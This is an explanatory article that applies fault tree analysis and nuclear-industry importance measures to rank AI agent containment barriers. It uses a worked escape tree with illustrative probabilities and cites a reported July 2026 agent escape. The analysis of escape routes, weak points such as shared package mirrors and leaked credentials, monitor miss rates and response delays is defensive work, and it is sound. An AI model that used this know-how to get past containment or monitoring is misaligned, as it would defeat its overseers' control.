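# Importance measures for ranking AI containment barriers

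## Containment barriers and the escape fault tree

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running commands, opening files and calling other software. Containing an agent means limiting what it can reach, whatever it attempts. Developers use several safeguards at once, called barriers, and an agent usually has to get past more than one to escape, meaning to reach a system it has no permission to use. Fault tree analysis, which engineers first developed for missiles, maps the combinations of failures that would allow an escape. From the tree, analysts compute scores called importance measures. Each score measures how much the probability of an escape depends on one barrier, and analysts use the scores to rank the barriers.

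OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents it was testing internally escaped their environment and got into another company's systems. A developer who wants to prevent another escape must decide which barrier to strengthen first, and it helps to know what each barrier does.

### What each barrier does

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes two ways of limiting the damage an agent can do. In supervision, a person or a second model looks at what the agent is doing and approves or refuses it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Containment proper sets hard limits on what the agent is able to do. Monitoring is a form of supervision, but it still counts as a barrier in an analysis of escapes, because an agent that somebody halts in time has not escaped in the sense that matters.

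Virtual-machine isolation runs the agent's commands on a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. A layer called the hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the host computer. Containers are a lighter alternative that separates programs from one another but leaves them all on the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, people have broken out of containers through kernel flaws, whereas an agent in a virtual machine must first defeat a separation that the hardware enforces. However, virtual machines take time to start, and Anthropic's corporate customers found that their own security software could not monitor activity inside them.

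Egress filtering limits which outside addresses the agent's environment can contact, usually through an allowlist of domains. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a review of recent agent incidents, recommends refusing every connection by default and enforcing the rules outside the machines that the agent controls, because an agent that took over its own machine could otherwise switch the filter off. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, build this separation into hardware. They pair the agent's virtual machine with a second one that carries all its network and storage traffic, so the network rules hold even if the agent has complete control of the first. However a filter is enforced, the agent can use every function available at a permitted address, including functions nobody considered when approving it, so Anthropic came to regard each allowlist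 entry as a grant of capability.

Agents also need material from the internet, especially software packages. Developers therefore run internal services, such as package mirrors and web caches, that fetch and store this material so that agents don't need direct internet access. Many agents share these services, which often have network connections that the agents lack. An agent that takes over a service gains its network access. Hardening a shared service means removing functions it doesn't need, fixing its flaws and isolating it from everything else. *From Reactive Containment* recommends that developers treat mirrors and caches as security boundaries rather than as ordinary infrastructure. OpenAI now says that it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services so that none provides a less protected route around the main boundary.

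Credential isolation keeps passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems out of the agent's reach. In Anthropic's desktop product, the user's credentials stay on the host computer, and the virtual machine receives only a token with narrow permissions, which Anthropic's system can revoke separately. *Tracekit Box* describes an older technique, credential brokering, in which a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the secret to outgoing requests so that the agent can use it without holding it. When a task only needs something that looks like a secret, *From Reactive Containment* recommends a synthetic one or a honeytoken, a decoy whose use reveals the theft.

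Monitoring means watching the agent's actions or reasoning and stopping it in time. Detection without a stop counts as failure. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. If an agent escapes during that hour, the barrier has failed even though the alarm worked. Monitors also miss things. Anthropic's automatic command reviewer lets through about 17% of what the company calls overeager actions, at a setting where it blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless ones. *From Reactive Containment* prefers monitoring actions and their effects to monitoring the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete or unfaithful.

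A developer may have all of these barriers without applying them to every agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside reviewers to work within AI companies, describes containment as the backstop if monitoring fails, and notes that only some of Anthropic's internal agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. For an agent without a sandbox, virtual-machine isolation has a failure probability of 1.

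### Why put the barriers in order

Standard security advice is to use all of these barriers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies in five countries wrote together, recommends "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls" and lists dozens of practices, including segmented networks, credentials issued only when needed, and monitoring that can pause an agent. OpenAI likewise wants several independent controls for each security objective. This advice seems sound, but it gives little help to a small team with a limited budget. Every barrier competes for the same money and staff, and most make the agent slower or less useful.

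Other industries have long faced this problem. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's manual for its engineers, that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the probability of the accident. By identifying these events, some organisations were able to cut the resources they spent by as much as 40% without making the accident more likely.

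The same handbook adds that importances tend to fall into groups that differ by orders of magnitude, and that the ranking then hardly depends on how precise the data are. That would help with AI containment, where precise data are scarce. But this pattern was observed in valves, relays and thrusters, most of which have a record of failures over many hours of use. Much of a ranking's value depends on whether barriers against an agent also separate this cleanly, which is an open question.

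### How a fault tree works

H. A. Watson had the idea of drawing the causes of a system failure as a logic diagram in the early 1960s, when Bell Telephone Laboratories was studying the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Andrews and Lunt give a short history in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and identifies its possible immediate causes, then the possible causes of each of those, and so on. The process ends at basic events, which are failures or conditions that the analyst gives a probability and does not break down further.

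Gates connect the levels of the fault tree. Under an AND gate, the higher event happens only if all the events below it happen. For example, a spacecraft loses power if both fuel cells and the battery fail. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough. For example, a valve is shut if the hardware jams or if somebody forgot to open it after a test.

The analyst extracts the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. These sets capture the tree's logic, so two trees with the same logic have the same minimal cut sets even if they are drawn differently. A set with only one event deserves immediate attention because that one failure is enough to cause the accident.

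A fault tree covers only the causes that its author thought realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues stress, so a route nobody thought of adds nothing to the total. It also treats every event as either happening or not, so a monitor that notices an agent late, or a filter that leaks a little, has to be classed as either working or failed.

### The worked tree

What follows uses a small example fault tree. Its top event is that, during one run on one task, an agent reaches an outside system without permission and nobody stops it in time. The tree has six basic events, whose probabilities are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not measurements.

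| Basic event | Meaning | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent attempts to get out | 0.05 |
| M | Monitoring fails to stop it in time | 0.2 |
| E | The egress filter fails | 0.01 |
| C | Credential isolation fails | 0.3 |
| S | The agent takes over a shared service | 0.05 |
| V | Virtual-machine isolation fails | 0.02 |

A is a condition, and the other five are barrier failures. Each of those five numbers is the probability that the barrier fails when it is needed during an escape attempt. The 0.2 for monitoring is therefore its probability of failing against an agent that is trying to escape, which may be much higher than in ordinary operation.

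At the top of the tree stands an AND gate with three inputs: an attempt, failed monitoring and an open route. The open route is an OR gate. One way to satisfy it is for the egress filter to fail, which puts the agent in direct contact with the outside. The other way is indirect. By taking over a shared service or breaking out of its virtual machine, the agent reaches a neighbouring system inside the developer's network, and from there it needs a credential to go further. So the second branch is an AND gate that joins C to a last OR gate over S and V. With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the whole tree fits on one line:

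Top event = A · M · (E + C · (S + V))

This is a simplification. If a shared service had its own open connection to the internet, S would allow escape without C, and the tree would need another branch.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the minimal cut sets. There are three, and the probability of each is the product of its members' probabilities.

| Minimal cut set | Product | Illustrative probability |
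|---|---|---|
| A-M-E | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.00010 |
| A-M-C-S | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.00015 |
| A-M-C-V | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.02 | 0.00006 |

In this example, escape through a shared service is more probable than escape by the direct route, even though it requires three barriers to fail and the direct route requires only two, monitoring and the egress filter. Counting barriers would therefore be misleading, because credential isolation and the shared service are both weak while the filter is strong.

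The tree also shows how an escape can be prevented. Stamatelatos and colleagues define a path set as a group of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. The worked tree has four minimal path sets. An escape is prevented if the agent never attempts one or if monitoring never fails. It is also prevented if the egress filter holds, but only if either credential isolation or both the shared services and the virtual machine hold as well.

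Adding up the three cut sets gives a top-event probability of 0.00031. Much fault tree software uses this shortcut, called the rare event approximation, which slightly overestimates the probability. Working up the tree gives the exact figure. The chance that S or V occurs is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.069. Multiplying by 0.3 for C gives 0.0207 for the indirect route. The chance that at least one route is open is then 0.01 + 0.0207 − 0.01 × 0.0207, or 0.030493. Multiplying this by 0.05 and 0.2 gives a top-event probability of 0.000305.

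The gap comes from double counting. In some runs the agent would both take over a shared service and break out of its virtual machine, while credential isolation and monitoring had also failed. The plain sum counts this single escape twice because two cut sets have occurred. The overlaps between pairs of cut sets total 0.0000051. Subtracting that total, and adding back 0.00000003 for the case where all three cut sets occur, gives 0.000305 again.

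Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the shortcut reliable when basic-event probabilities are below 0.1. M and C both exceed that limit, but the error is still under 2%. M multiplies all three cut sets alike, so its size does not affect the relative error, and C is always multiplied by a small probability. Andrews and Lunt give a second shortcut, which multiplies the probabilities that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. It also gives 0.00031 here, because it treats the cut sets as independent, although they all share A and M. An error of this size hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about any real input.

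An escape probability of 0.000305 means about one escape in every 3,300 runs. If the illustrative numbers held, a developer with 10,000 such runs a year would expect around three escapes.

The calculation also makes two assumptions. The first is that the failures are independent, which is necessary for multiplying their probabilities. Monitoring must fail 20% of the time whether or not the egress filter has failed, and a single misconfiguration that disabled both would violate this assumption. The second is that the agent tries every route, since the OR gates treat every open route as one that the agent finds and uses. An agent that tested the egress filter and then gave up would escape with a probability of only 0.0001. OpenAI advises defenders to expect attackers that pursue several avenues at the same time.

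## What each importance measure computes

The analyst scores a barrier in the worked tree by recalculating the top-event probability twice, once assuming the barrier always fails and once assuming it never fails, with all other inputs unchanged. The main measures are differences and ratios of those two results and the original probability of 0.000305, or about one escape in 3,300 runs.

In the formulas, q is the barrier's failure probability, and Q is the top-event probability with every input at its usual value. Q(1) is the top-event probability if the barrier is certain to fail, and Q(0) is the top-event probability if the barrier never fails.

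### Birnbaum importance

The simplest measure subtracts one recalculated probability from the other:

Birnbaum importance = Q(1) − Q(0)

If the egress filter has failed, a route is always open, so the agent escapes whenever it makes an attempt and monitoring fails. Q(1) is therefore 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. If the filter is perfect, the agent has only the indirect route, which is open with probability 0.0207. Q(0) is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.0207, or 0.000207. The filter's Birnbaum importance is the difference, 0.009793.

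Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, trace the measure to a 1969 proposal by Z. W. Birnbaum and derive it from the rule of total probability. A barrier either fails, with probability q, or works, with probability 1 − q. The top-event probability is the weighted average of the two cases:

Q = q × Q(1) + (1 − q) × Q(0) = Q(0) + q × [Q(1) − Q(0)]

If failures are independent, neither Q(1) nor Q(0) depends on q, so a graph of Q against q is a straight line that starts at Q(0) and has the Birnbaum importance as its slope. For the filter, the line is Q = 0.000207 + 0.009793q. At the illustrative value of 0.01 it gives 0.000305, as before. If the filter's true failure probability were 0.02, Q would be 0.000403, about a third higher. The same argument applies to every basic event in the tree. Each line is exact for any change in that one input, however large, but may not be exact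 if another input changes too.

Birnbaum importance is also a probability. Andrews and Lunt define it as the probability that the rest of the system is in a critical state, where the component's failure would make the system fail. For the filter, this state occurs when there is an attempt, monitoring fails and the indirect route is closed. Its probability is 0.05 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.0207), which is again 0.009793.

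Counting critical states ranks the barriers without any failure probabilities. Lambert's doctoral thesis, *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (1975), describes this variant, which Birnbaum named structural importance. For any one barrier in the worked tree, the other five basic events can combine in 32 ways. Monitoring is critical in 11 of these, the egress filter in 5, credential isolation in 3, and the shared service and virtual-machine isolation in 1 each. A developer who knew only the layout of the barriers could use this order as a starting point. Doing so amounts to assuming that every barrier is as likely to fail as to hold, which is a poor description of most barriers.

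Even with good probabilities, Birnbaum importance has a serious weakness, because it ignores how likely the barrier itself is to fail. Lambert gives the example of lightning that strikes a missile and launches it. Suppose this has a probability of one in a billion per year, while all other causes of an accidental launch add up to one in ten million. Lightning then accounts for only about 1% of the risk, but its Birnbaum importance is almost exactly 1, the highest possible score, because such a strike would certainly launch the missile.

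Lambert objects that the measure compares equal absolute reductions in failure probability, which make little sense when the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. In the worked tree, a reduction of 0.01 would make the egress filter perfect but would only take credential isolation from 0.30 to 0.29. Lambert therefore prefers to compare equal percentage reductions.

Birnbaum importance is still useful for deciding which inputs to study. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating the measure for each basic event, and then spending most of the time on better data for the events that score highest. For a tree like this one, the analyst should multiply each event's Birnbaum importance by the plausible error in its estimate before choosing. An error of 0.01 in the filter's failure probability would shift Q by 32%, and the same error for credential isolation would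 shift it by 2%, but an estimate of 0.3 could easily be wrong by 0.1 or more.

### Fussell-Vesely importance

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) takes the barrier's own failure probability into account. It is the share of the top-event probability that would disappear if the barrier were perfect:

FV = [Q − Q(0)] / Q

For the egress filter this is (0.000305 − 0.000207) / 0.000305, or 0.321. A perfect filter would prevent about 32% of escapes.

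The straight line connects FV to Birnbaum importance. Since Q = Q(0) + q × Birnbaum importance, the amount that a perfect barrier removes, Q − Q(0), equals q × Birnbaum importance. Dividing by Q gives

FV = Birnbaum importance × q / Q

For the filter, 0.009793 × 0.01 / 0.000305 is 0.321, as expected. With the same identity, the lightning in Lambert's example ranks low, as it should, because its Birnbaum importance of nearly 1 is multiplied by a probability of one in a billion.

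The measure is named after William Vesely and J. B. Fussell. Lambert credits the idea to Vesely, then at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, citing a 1974 private communication, and to Fussell, who described it in print. *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics* (Fussell, 1975) presented it as part of a simple method for calculating a system's reliability and the importance of each component.

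They define FV slightly differently from the definition above, as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the barrier has occurred, divided by Q. The egress filter appears in one cut set, A-M-E, which has a probability of 0.0001, so its FV is 0.0001 / 0.000305 = 0.328. The perfect-barrier form gives 0.321. The 0.007 difference comes from escapes in which the filter failed while the indirect route was also open. The cut-set form includes these escapes because the filter's failure contributed to them, while the perfect-barrier form leaves them out because the agent would have escaped anyway.

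Lambert makes the same point about repairs. If two cut sets have occurred, repairing a component in only one of them does not restore the system, so a component's failure can contribute to system failure without being critical. Lambert, like Haugen and Rausand, uses "Fussell-Vesely" for the cut-set form and "criticality importance" for the perfect-barrier form. Terminology still varies. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, treat Fussell-Vesely importance and "fractional contribution" as separate measures and examine how the calculation method affects them. Comparing FV figures from two analyses therefore requires knowing which formula each analyst used.

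The two forms give similar values and the same ranking for the worked tree. The cut-set form gives 0.679 for credential isolation, compared with 0.672 for the perfect-barrier form, 0.492 compared with 0.477 for the shared service, and 0.197 compared with 0.185 for virtual-machine isolation. The values would differ more in a weaker system where several routes were often open at once. The perfect-barrier form suits a developer planning improvements, because it measures what an improvement could achieve. The cut-set form suits an investigator after an escape. Under the illustrative inputs, the investigator would find that the egress filter had failed in 32.8% of cases.

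### Risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

The remaining two measures are ratios:

Risk achievement worth (RAW) = Q(1) / Q

Risk reduction worth (RRW) = Q / Q(0)

If the egress filter is certain to fail, the top-event probability rises from 0.000305 to 0.01, so the filter's RAW is 32.8. If the filter never fails, the probability falls to 0.000207, so its RRW is 1.47.

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined both ratios in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They concluded that the worth of a reactor's containment building and safety functions had to be measured in two ways. RRW measures how much further a feature could reduce the risk, and RAW measures how much the feature does to keep the risk at its present level. They recommended RRW for choosing improvements and RAW for choosing what to maintain and check.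 In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) applied both measures to human actions as well as design features, which is helpful here because monitoring often relies on a person to stop the agent.

RRW contains no information beyond FV. Since Q(0) = Q × (1 − FV),

RRW = 1 / (1 − FV)

so the two always give the same ranking. Haugen and Rausand list a third equivalent, the improvement potential, which is simply Q − Q(0). For the egress filter it is 0.000098, or about one escape in every 10,000 runs. FV is usually the most convenient of the three because it stays between 0 and 1. RRW becomes infinite for a barrier such as monitoring, whose perfection would rule out the top event altogether.

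RAW does add something. By the straight line, Q(1) exceeds Q by (1 − q) × Birnbaum importance. Dividing by Q and replacing Birnbaum importance / Q with FV / q gives

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − q) / q

For the filter this is 1 + 0.321 × 0.99 / 0.01, or 32.8. The fraction (1 − q) / q is the odds that the barrier works, here 99 to 1.

Because of these identities, an analyst who has Birnbaum importance, q and Q can calculate the other measures with a few divisions. Modern software works in much the same way. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that converts a fault tree into a decision diagram, calculates Birnbaum importance from the two conditional probabilities the diagram gives, and then derives the other measures. The tool does not need the rare event approximation.

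### The scores of the five barriers

Repeating the filter's calculation for the other barriers gives the following scores, all on the illustrative inputs. The rows follow the order of FV.

| Barrier | q | Q(1) | Q(0) | Birnbaum | FV | RRW | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (M) | 0.2 | 0.00152 | 0 | 0.0015 | 1.00 | infinite | 5.0 |
| Credential isolation (C) | 0.3 | 0.00078 | 0.00010 | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 3.05 | 2.6 |
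| Shared service (S) | 0.05 | 0.00307 | 0.00016 | 0.0029 | 0.48 | 1.91 | 10.1 |
| Egress filter (E) | 0.01 | 0.01000 | 0.00021 | 0.0098 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 32.8 |
| Virtual-machine isolation (V) | 0.02 | 0.00307 | 0.00025 | 0.0028 | 0.19 | 1.23 | 10.1 |

Monitoring has an FV of exactly 1 because it belongs to every minimal cut set, so no escape happens without its failure. The shared service and virtual-machine isolation have the same RAW because they feed the same OR gate, so if either fails, the agent is certain to reach a neighbouring system. Their FVs differ because the shared service fails two and a half times as often.

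### What to improve and what to protect

The order by RAW is almost the reverse of the order by FV. Credential isolation ranks second by FV and last by RAW, while the egress filter ranks fourth by FV and first by RAW, with a wide lead. Birnbaum importance ranks the barriers much as RAW does because it equals Q × (RAW − 1 + FV), and FV, which can never exceed 1, seldom changes the order. Here FV breaks the tie between the shared service and virtual-machine isolation.

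The reversal occurs because the formula for RAW multiplies FV by the odds that the barrier works, which are 99 to 1 for the filter but only 7 to 3 for credential isolation. FV is at most 1, so RAW is at most 1 / q. Credential isolation fails in 30% of attempts, so its RAW could not exceed 3.3 even if every escape depended on its failure. The everyday figures already include 30% of the harm that its absence could do, compared with only 1% for the filter. Perfecting the filter would gain little because it already fails so rarely, but the low escape rate depends heavily on keeping its failures rare.

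Birnbaum importance and FV can also produce the same order, as they do in Andrews and Lunt's example of a system with four components whose failure probabilities are all either 0.1 or 0.2. In the worked tree, the barriers' failure probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.3, a factor of 30, which is enough to outweigh most of the differences in FV. A developer has more need for both kinds of score when the barriers' failure probabilities differ more.

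FV helps a developer choose which barrier to strengthen. With the illustrative inputs, the candidates are monitoring, credential isolation and the shared service, and another layer of egress rules would be a poor use of the same effort. RAW helps the developer decide which barriers must not be lost. A high RAW for the filter is a reason to test it after every configuration change, limit who can edit the allowlist, and refuse to start an agent when the filter is down.

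RAW is also the right measure for temporary exceptions. Suppose an engineer wants to switch off the filter for an afternoon in which agents will make 100 runs. Each run would carry 32.8 times the ordinary risk, so the afternoon would carry about as much risk as 3,280 ordinary runs, or one expected escape. The same afternoon without credential isolation would carry the risk of only 257 ordinary runs. A developer who consulted only FV would wrongly protect credential isolation more carefully than the filter.

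### Improving two barriers at once

Halving a barrier's failure probability cuts the risk by half the barrier's FV, because risk is linear in that probability. Halving the failure probability of credential isolation cuts the risk by 33.6%, and doing the same for the shared service cuts it by 23.9%. Recalculating the tree with both halved gives a reduction of 45.5%, less than the 57.5% sum of the separate reductions.

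The two barriers guard the same route. Once credential isolation fails half as often, an agent that takes over a shared service is less likely to get any further, so there is less left for a stronger service to prevent. Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues (2019), in *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*, who checked properties of importance measures with proof software, give a formula for how strongly two components interact. It uses four top-event probabilities, in which the first number in each bracket is the state of one barrier and the second that of the other (1 for surely failed, 0 for perfect):

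Interaction = Q(1,1) − Q(1,0) − Q(0,1) + Q(0,0)

For credential isolation and the shared service, this is 0.01 − 0.000298 − 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.009702. Multiplying it by the two reductions, 0.15 and 0.025, gives 0.000036, or 12% of Q, which accounts for all of the missing benefit.

The result is different for barriers on different routes, such as the egress filter and credential isolation. Halving the filter's failure probability alone cuts the risk by 16.1%. Adding the separate reductions for the two barriers gives 49.7%, while halving both failure probabilities together cuts the risk by 49.8%. The shared service initially has a higher FV than the filter, but once a developer has halved the failure probability of credential isolation, the filter's FV rises to 0.49 and the shared service's falls to 0.36. Improving the filter then reduces the risk more, so it is sensible to recalculate the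 tree after each improvement before choosing the next.

Because of the same overlap, the FVs of the five barriers add up to 2.66 rather than 1. One escape involves several failures and counts towards the FV of each.

RAW scores are no easier to combine. Losing the shared service and virtual-machine isolation together multiplies the risk by 10.1, the same as losing either alone. Credential isolation and the shared service have separate scores of 2.6 and 10.1, but losing both multiplies the risk by 32.8 because their joint failure opens a route, just as losing the filter does.

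Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) state in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that there is no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), that a group may be significant to risk even when its individual members are not. A developer planning to move several barriers onto a new platform should therefore score the change as a whole by recalculating the tree.

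Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed a measure that does add up. Their differential importance measure (DIM) considers a small change in every input at once and gives each input its share of the resulting change in Q:

DIM of a barrier = (Birnbaum importance × change in q) / (sum of the same product over all barriers)

DIM depends on how the analyst assumes the inputs change. If every failure probability changes by the same percentage, DIM is the barrier's FV divided by the sum of all the FVs. In the worked tree this gives 0.38 for monitoring, 0.25 for credential isolation, 0.18 for the shared service, 0.12 for the filter and 0.07 for virtual-machine isolation. If every failure probability changes by the same absolute amount, DIM is proportional to Birnbaum importance, and the filter's share rises from 0.12 to 0.55. The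 two rankings still disagree, but the analyst has to state the assumption behind the choice.

The shares sum to 1, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. Under equal percentage changes, the three barriers on the indirect route account for 0.50. Borgonovo (2007), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, found that this additivity is exact and requires no further model runs, whereas an analyst cannot estimate a group's Birnbaum or criticality importance.

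This makes DIM a good tool for dividing responsibility among teams or subsystems. It is less useful for large improvements because it adds only the slopes and ignores the interaction between barriers. If credential isolation and the shared service each failed 1% less often, adding the slopes would give a reduction of 1.15%, close to the true 1.14%. If each failed half as often, it would give 57.5%, the same overestimate as before. AI developers are likely to make large changes, such as replacing a package mirror or withdrawing a class of credentials, so they should recalculate the tree, which takes seconds with five barriers.

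### Dividing by cost

FV leaves out what an improvement costs. For a proposal that would lower a barrier's failure probability from q to some new value, the benefit per unit of cost is

Birnbaum importance × (q − new value) / cost

For small, gradual improvements, the next hour of work should go to the barrier with the highest ratio of Birnbaum importance to the cost of lowering q by a fixed small amount. Most containment work comes in larger pieces, so the next table supposes that a team could halve the failure probability of any barrier. The costs in the table are illustrative, like the other inputs.

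| Barrier | Illustrative cost (staff-weeks) | Reduction in escape risk | Percentage points per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10 | 50.0% | 5.0 |
| Credential isolation | 8 | 33.6% | 4.2 |
| Shared service | 3 | 23.9% | 8.0 |
| Egress filter | 6 | 16.1% | 2.7 |
| Virtual-machine isolation | 4 | 9.3% | 2.3 |

The shared service ranks third by Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance, but first when the ranking accounts for the staff time each improvement takes. If the team has 13 staff-weeks, it should improve the shared service and monitoring, which would together cut the risk by 61.9%.

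Picking the best ratio first does not always give the largest reduction. With only 11 weeks, the team would start with the shared service, which would leave too little time for monitoring. It would then spend the remaining 8 weeks on credential isolation, for a total reduction of 45.5%. Spending 10 weeks on monitoring alone would have achieved 50%.

Lambert treats this as a problem of choosing one version of each component. Each version has its own price and failure rate, and the selection must meet limits on total cost and on the probability of system failure. The number of possible selections grows quickly with the size of the plant, so Lambert uses an importance measure to guide the search. Five barriers with two versions each give only 32 selections, so a developer can calculate them all.

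The hard part is estimating the costs. Halving a barrier's failure probability is also not a fully neutral standard of comparison, because it can be much harder for some barriers than for others. Reducing the failure probability of credential isolation from 0.3 to 0.15 may only require someone to find and remove forgotten tokens, while reducing that of a good filter from 0.01 to 0.005 may mean hunting for rare faults. The cost should also include the work that agents can no longer do, since a stricter allowlist or a slower approval process reduces what they get done on every run.

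### The attempt as a target

The rankings omit event A, an attempt by the agent to get out, because it is not a barrier. It has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 20. Halving its probability would halve the risk, as would halving monitoring's failure probability, and doing both would cut the risk by 75%. Haugen and Rausand note that a basic event may be an operator's error or something external, and that removing it from the tree is equivalent to replacing it with an event that cannot occur. A developer can treat attempts the same way. Training can make an agent less inclined to look for a way out, and the developer can write prompts that clearly identify off-limits systems or avoid tasks that the agent cannot finish from inside its environment. These steps belong in the same cost-benefit comparison as the barriers.

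The RAW of 20 is 1 / 0.05, the reciprocal of the event's probability, as it is for any event that appears in every minimal cut set. It describes the case where every run includes an attempt, for instance because somebody has instructed the agent to break out. The barriers would then work without any help from the agent's good behaviour, and the escape probability would be 0.0061, or one escape in 164 runs.

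The probability of an attempt is probably the hardest input to estimate, but it does not affect the ranking of the barriers. It multiplies Q, Q(1) and Q(0) alike, so it cancels out of every barrier's FV, RRW and RAW. If one developer thought attempts happened in one run in 20 and another thought one in 20,000, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 1,000, and they would disagree about how much money to spend. They would still agree on every FV and RAW in the table, and therefore on which barrier to spend it on first.

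This cancellation assumes that attempts and barrier failures are independent, but training could make them dependent. If training eliminated the clumsy attempts and left those that are hard to notice, the probability of an attempt might fall from 0.05 to 0.025 while monitoring's failure probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4. The top-event probability would then stay at 0.000305.

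## How nuclear plants have used these rankings

American nuclear plants have the longest record of acting on importance scores. The top event in their models is damage to the reactor core, which analysts express as a frequency per year. Each plant's model has thousands of basic events, compared with six in the worked tree. Operators use the scores to help decide how closely to watch a pump or a valve, and how much testing and paperwork it needs.

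### Two rules for sorting equipment

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its maintenance rule in July 1991 and gave plants five years to prepare. Operators must show that maintenance keeps their equipment working, with goals that reflect how much each item matters to safety. The rule is brief, as the NRC (1997) noted, so an industry body wrote the practical guidance, NUMARC 93-01. The NRC still endorses an updated version, with exceptions.

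Under that guidance, an item is probably significant if its RRW exceeds 1.005, if its RAW is at least 2, or if it appears in the cut sets that together make up about 90% of the core damage frequency. These tests pick out different items, so a plant should run all of them and give the results to a panel of experts. Items that the panel judges significant get their own reliability or availability targets. Other equipment that runs during normal operation is usually examined only after a plant-wide problem, such as an unplanned shutdown.

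The other rule, 10 CFR 50.69, dates from 2004 and is voluntary. The original regulations, which predate most operating experience, listed accidents that a plant must withstand and labelled the equipment needed to withstand them "safety-related". That label brings extra requirements for quality assurance, testing and documentation. Risk models later showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affected the risk, while some equipment without the label affected it substantially. The NRC wanted to remove the unnecessary burden. An operator who adopts 50.69 may relax the extra requirements for safety-related equipment of low significance, but must maintain or strengthen the treatment of significant equipment, whether or not it has the label.

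### The thresholds

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) sets out the industry's method for this sorting. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) is the successor to the body that wrote NUMARC 93-01, and "SSC" stands for structures, systems and components. An item becomes a candidate for the significant group if it exceeds any of three thresholds. NEI illustrates them with a motor-operated valve.

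| Score | Threshold | Example valve |
|---|---|---|
| FV, summed over all the item's basic events | 0.005 | 0.0108 |
| Highest RAW among the item's own basic events | 2 | 1.7 |
| Highest RAW among common-cause events that include the item | 20 | 54 |

The FV threshold is nearly the same as the RRW test in the maintenance guidance, because an RRW of 1.005 corresponds to an FV of 0.00498. An item exceeds the FV threshold if making it perfectly reliable would prevent more than one accident in 200. NEI sets a higher RAW threshold for common-cause events because they disable two or more redundant items together and so should raise risk more.

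The valve has six basic events, including failure to open, being closed for maintenance, and failing together with one or both of the other two valves. Each event has an FV below 0.005, but their sum reaches that value. The valve's RAW is below 2, presumably because the other two can do the same job. Losing all three valves to one cause would multiply the risk by 54, so all three are candidates.

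Plants use FV and RAW together because either one alone would overlook some important equipment. RAW cannot exceed 1 / q, so an item that fails more than half the time cannot reach 2, however many accidents involve it. In the worked tree, if credential isolation failed in more than 43% of attempts, its RAW would drop below 2, even though a perfect version would then prevent about three-quarters of escapes. FV can overlook items that rarely fail. If virtual-machine isolation failed only once in 2,500 attempts, its FV would be 0.0045, just under the threshold, but losing it would still multiply the risk by 12.

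### The thresholds on the worked tree

With the illustrative inputs, all five barriers exceed both thresholds. Virtual-machine isolation has the lowest FV, 0.19, which is 37 times the threshold, and credential isolation has the lowest RAW, 2.6. The 90% test does not separate the barriers either. The two largest cut sets make up only 81% of the total, so the test also includes the third, which contains virtual-machine isolation.

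An FV threshold of 0.005 suits a model in which risk is spread over thousands of events. In a tree with five barriers and three cut sets, almost any barrier worth including will exceed it. A developer could choose stricter thresholds but would have to justify them, and the order of the scores already shows where to start.

The common-cause threshold, a RAW of 20, does separate some pairs of barriers from others. The worked tree has no common-cause events, but a developer can calculate a RAW for each pair as if one cause had disabled both barriers. Eight of the ten pairs exceed 20. The pair of monitoring and the egress filter scores highest, at 164, because every attempt succeeds without them. The two pairs below 20 are monitoring with credential isolation, at 12.8, and the shared service with virtual-machine isolation, at 10.1, which is also the RAW for either of those two alone.

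### Why a panel reviews the result

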